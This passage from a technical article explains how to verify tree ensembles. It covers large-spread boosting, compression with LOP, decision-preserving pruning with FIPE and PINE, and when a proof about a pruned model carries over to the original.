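The paper also lists the number of changed features among the distances for which verification is NP-hard. However, its algorithm for that case takes time proportional to the number of leaves times the number of changes allowed, which is polynomial because an attacker can't change more features than the model has. The algorithm does require a severe restriction on the model. No two trees may share a feature, because an attacker who may change a feature by any amount can cross all its thresholds.

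A modified version of LightGBM, a standard boosting library, trains these models. Once a tree has used a threshold, later trees cannot use any threshold too close to it on the same feature. The program may eventually run out of permitted splits and stop adding trees. Because each new tree corrects its predecessors' errors under the same restriction, boosting loses much less accuracy than adjusting a finished forest does.

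The next table uses the largest-change distance and the largest radius tested on each dataset. To compare verification times, the researchers trained an ordinary model of the same size as the large-spread one and checked 500 inputs.

| Dataset | Accuracy of both models | Robust, ordinary | Robust, large-spread | Time, ordinary (Silva) | Time, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 97% | 47–89% | 88% | 3,448 s | 4 s |
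| MNIST | 99% | 75–95% | 97% | 3 s | 3 s |
| Webspam | 99% | 61–97% | 96% | 2,142 s | 4 s |

Here, large-spread training gives exact robustness figures with no measurable loss of accuracy. For Webspam, an exact figure replaces an inconclusive range of 36 points. The comparison may overstate the advantage, because Silva had only ten seconds per input for the robustness figures and the experiments did not include Veritas, which might have settled more of the ordinary models' cases. For the two other distances tested, large-spread training reduced accuracy by up to 3 points and did not always improve robustness. On Fashion-MNIST, with the sum of changes limited to 0.15, the share of robust inputs fell from 72% to 66%.

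*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* also covers two security tasks, detecting spam accounts and spam links on Twitter. It checks three properties around each test input:

- **Stability:** changing one feature that a spammer can easily alter moves the score by at most a fixed amount.
- **Maximum score decrease:** changing all such features together lowers the score by at most a fixed amount.
- **Small neighbourhood:** small changes to any features move the score only slightly.

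The large-spread models satisfied all three properties on every test input. They were at most 2 points less accurate than ordinary boosted models, and checking a property on all 63,401 test links took at most 12 seconds. The original definitions cover all possible inputs, but these checks cover only the regions around the test inputs.

Large-spread training does not make fairness easy to verify. The subset-sum ensemble used earlier to prove that sensitivity is NP-hard is large-spread at any radius, because each of its trees tests a different feature. Deciding whether a protected attribute can change the ensemble's decisions is still NP-hard. Keeping thresholds apart helps only when the search stays close to a given input.

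### Shrinking a model with little loss of accuracy

A bank may prefer to keep its existing training process and simplify the finished model. *Compressing tree ensembles through Level-wise Optimization and Pruning* (Devos, Martens and colleagues, 2025) gives easier verification as one reason to simplify, because the computation needed to verify an ensemble often grows exponentially with its size.

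The LOP method removes whole trees and parts of trees. If the leaves below a question have nearly the same value, LOP can replace the question and its leaves with a single leaf. This makes that tree slightly worse, so LOP adjusts the leaf values of other trees to compensate. It is designed to lose less than half a percentage point of performance on validation data.

Devos and colleagues compared LOP with four other methods on boosted models for 14 datasets:

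| Method | What it does | Average compression | Points of performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRL1 | removes whole trees | 1.5 times | 0 |
| Individual contributions | selects a subset of trees | 5.1 times | 0.4 |
| Global refinement | merges leaves with similar values | 7.9 times | 0.1 |
| ForestPrune | cuts trees off at a chosen level | 33.4 times | 0.4 |
| LOP | removes trees and subtrees, adjusts leaves | 50 times | 0.6 |

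According to the paper's abstract, LOP's compression is often 10 to 100 times better than that of competing methods. On these averages, it is 33 times better than the weakest competitor's but only 1.5 times better than ForestPrune's.

Compressing a model can change many of its decisions even when its accuracy barely falls. Suppose a two-class model is 85% accurate and its compressed version is 84.4% accurate. They could disagree on as few as 0.6% of inputs, or on as many as 30.6% if they are never wrong on the same input.

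### Keeping every decision the same

*Free Lunch in the Forest* (Emine, Forel and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPE, a method that removes trees from an ensemble without changing its decisions. FIPE looks for the smallest set of trees that, once reweighted, makes the same decision as the original ensemble on every possible input.

The program starts with a finite set of inputs and finds weights that make the smaller model reproduce the original's decisions on them. A MILP solver then searches the whole input space for inputs on which the two models disagree. If it finds any, the program adds them to the set and calculates new weights. When the solver proves that none exist, the smaller model is equivalent to the original.

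Finding the smallest equivalent ensemble is NP-hard. Emine and colleagues therefore also tested a faster version that minimises the sum of the weights instead of the number of trees. For ensembles of 50 trees, it produced models of the same size on 10 of 11 datasets. These are its results for larger ensembles, trained with an early boosting method called AdaBoost:

| Trees before | Average trees after | Pruning time, fastest and slowest dataset |
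|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 | 7 s to 27 min |
| 200 | 40 | 11 s to 1.7 h |
| 500 | 61 | 22 s to 4 h |
| 1,000 | 79 | 44 s to 7.5 h |

The larger the ensemble, the more of its trees were unnecessary. The savings were smaller for XGBoost models. In the experiments in *PINE* (Yajima and Matsui, 2026), FIPE removed an average of 35% of the trees from ensembles of 30 trees of depth 2, with a range of 3% to 71% across datasets.

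### Keeping decisions the same for likely inputs

FIPE has to preserve decisions even for inputs that describe people who could not exist. In the Adult dataset, one input that limited the pruning described a wife who had never married and whose education was both "preschool" and 13.5 years long. Yajima and Matsui developed PINE to ignore such inputs.

PINE first fits a simple probability model, in which each feature depends directly on at most one other, and uses it to score how unusual an input is. It then uses a separate set of real examples to choose a cut-off score. With 99 examples and a parameter α of 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score. A new input from the same population scores below the cut-off with a probability of at least 1 − α, or 90%. Finally, PINE runs FIPE's procedure, but the solver searches for disagreements only among inputs that score below the cut-off.

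On 12 datasets, PINE removed an average of 45% of the trees at α = 0.05 and 68% at α = 0.8. At the higher setting, the method guarantees matching decisions for only 20% of new inputs, although 99.15% of decisions on the test data stayed the same.

Deeper trees were much harder to remove. At α = 0.8, increasing the depth from 2 to 5 cut the average share of trees removed from 67% to 34% and raised the pruning time from 4 seconds to more than 15 minutes. At depth 5 and the same α, PINE removed almost no trees on six of the 12 datasets.

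### Are the smaller models faster to verify?

Ensembles produced by FIPE, PINE and LOP should be easy to verify, but the published results for these methods do not measure this. The times reported for FIPE and PINE are pruning times, and the results for LOP cover size and predictive performance. The large-spread experiments did measure verification time.

All three methods only remove trees or merge leaves, so they cannot lengthen the list of output configurations. Removing even a few trees can shorten it greatly, as the counts for the California housing model show. But a solver's running time depends on more than the number of trees, so a compression factor of 50 does not imply any particular speedup.

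FIPE's solver must compare the smaller model with the full original over the whole input space, which may be no easier than verifying the original. This work is worthwhile if the bank later runs many verification queries on the smaller model.

### What a proof about the smaller model covers

A proof about the smaller model applies directly to the bank's decisions if the bank deploys that model. If the bank keeps using the original, the value of the proof depends on how the two models are related.

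A proof about an ensemble compressed with LOP guarantees nothing about the original, because any decision may have changed. FIPE preserves every decision, so counterexamples carry over to the original, as does any property that depends only on decisions, including robustness, sensitivity and equal approval rates.

Proofs about the score of a pruned ensemble do not carry over to the unpruned one. Suppose the loan model had a fourth tree that returned −0.25 for debts below 20 and +0.25 otherwise. The three-tree model's score is never closer to zero than 0.5, so the fourth tree never changes a decision and FIPE could remove it. A verifier could then prove that a higher debt never raises the score of the three-tree model. In the four-tree model, raising the debt from 19 to 20 raises the score by 0.5. Proofs that involve confidence thresholds fail to carry over for the same reason.

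With PINE, a proof about decisions carries over only if every input it covers is below the cut-off. Even when an applicant is typical, a robustness check may include altered versions of their data that are unusual, and an attacker can choose those deliberately. A verifier can add the cut-off as a constraint, but the guarantee then excludes unusual inputs. Yajima and Matsui also warn that the guarantee fails if the population changes.

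PINE's overall guarantee gives small groups little protection. Suppose the smaller model may decide differently from the original for 5% of all applicants, and a minority makes up 10% of applicants. All the changed decisions could fall on that minority, affecting half its members. The two models' approval rates for the group could then differ by up to 50 percentage points, so a proof that the smaller model has equal approval rates across groups would guarantee almost nothing about the original.
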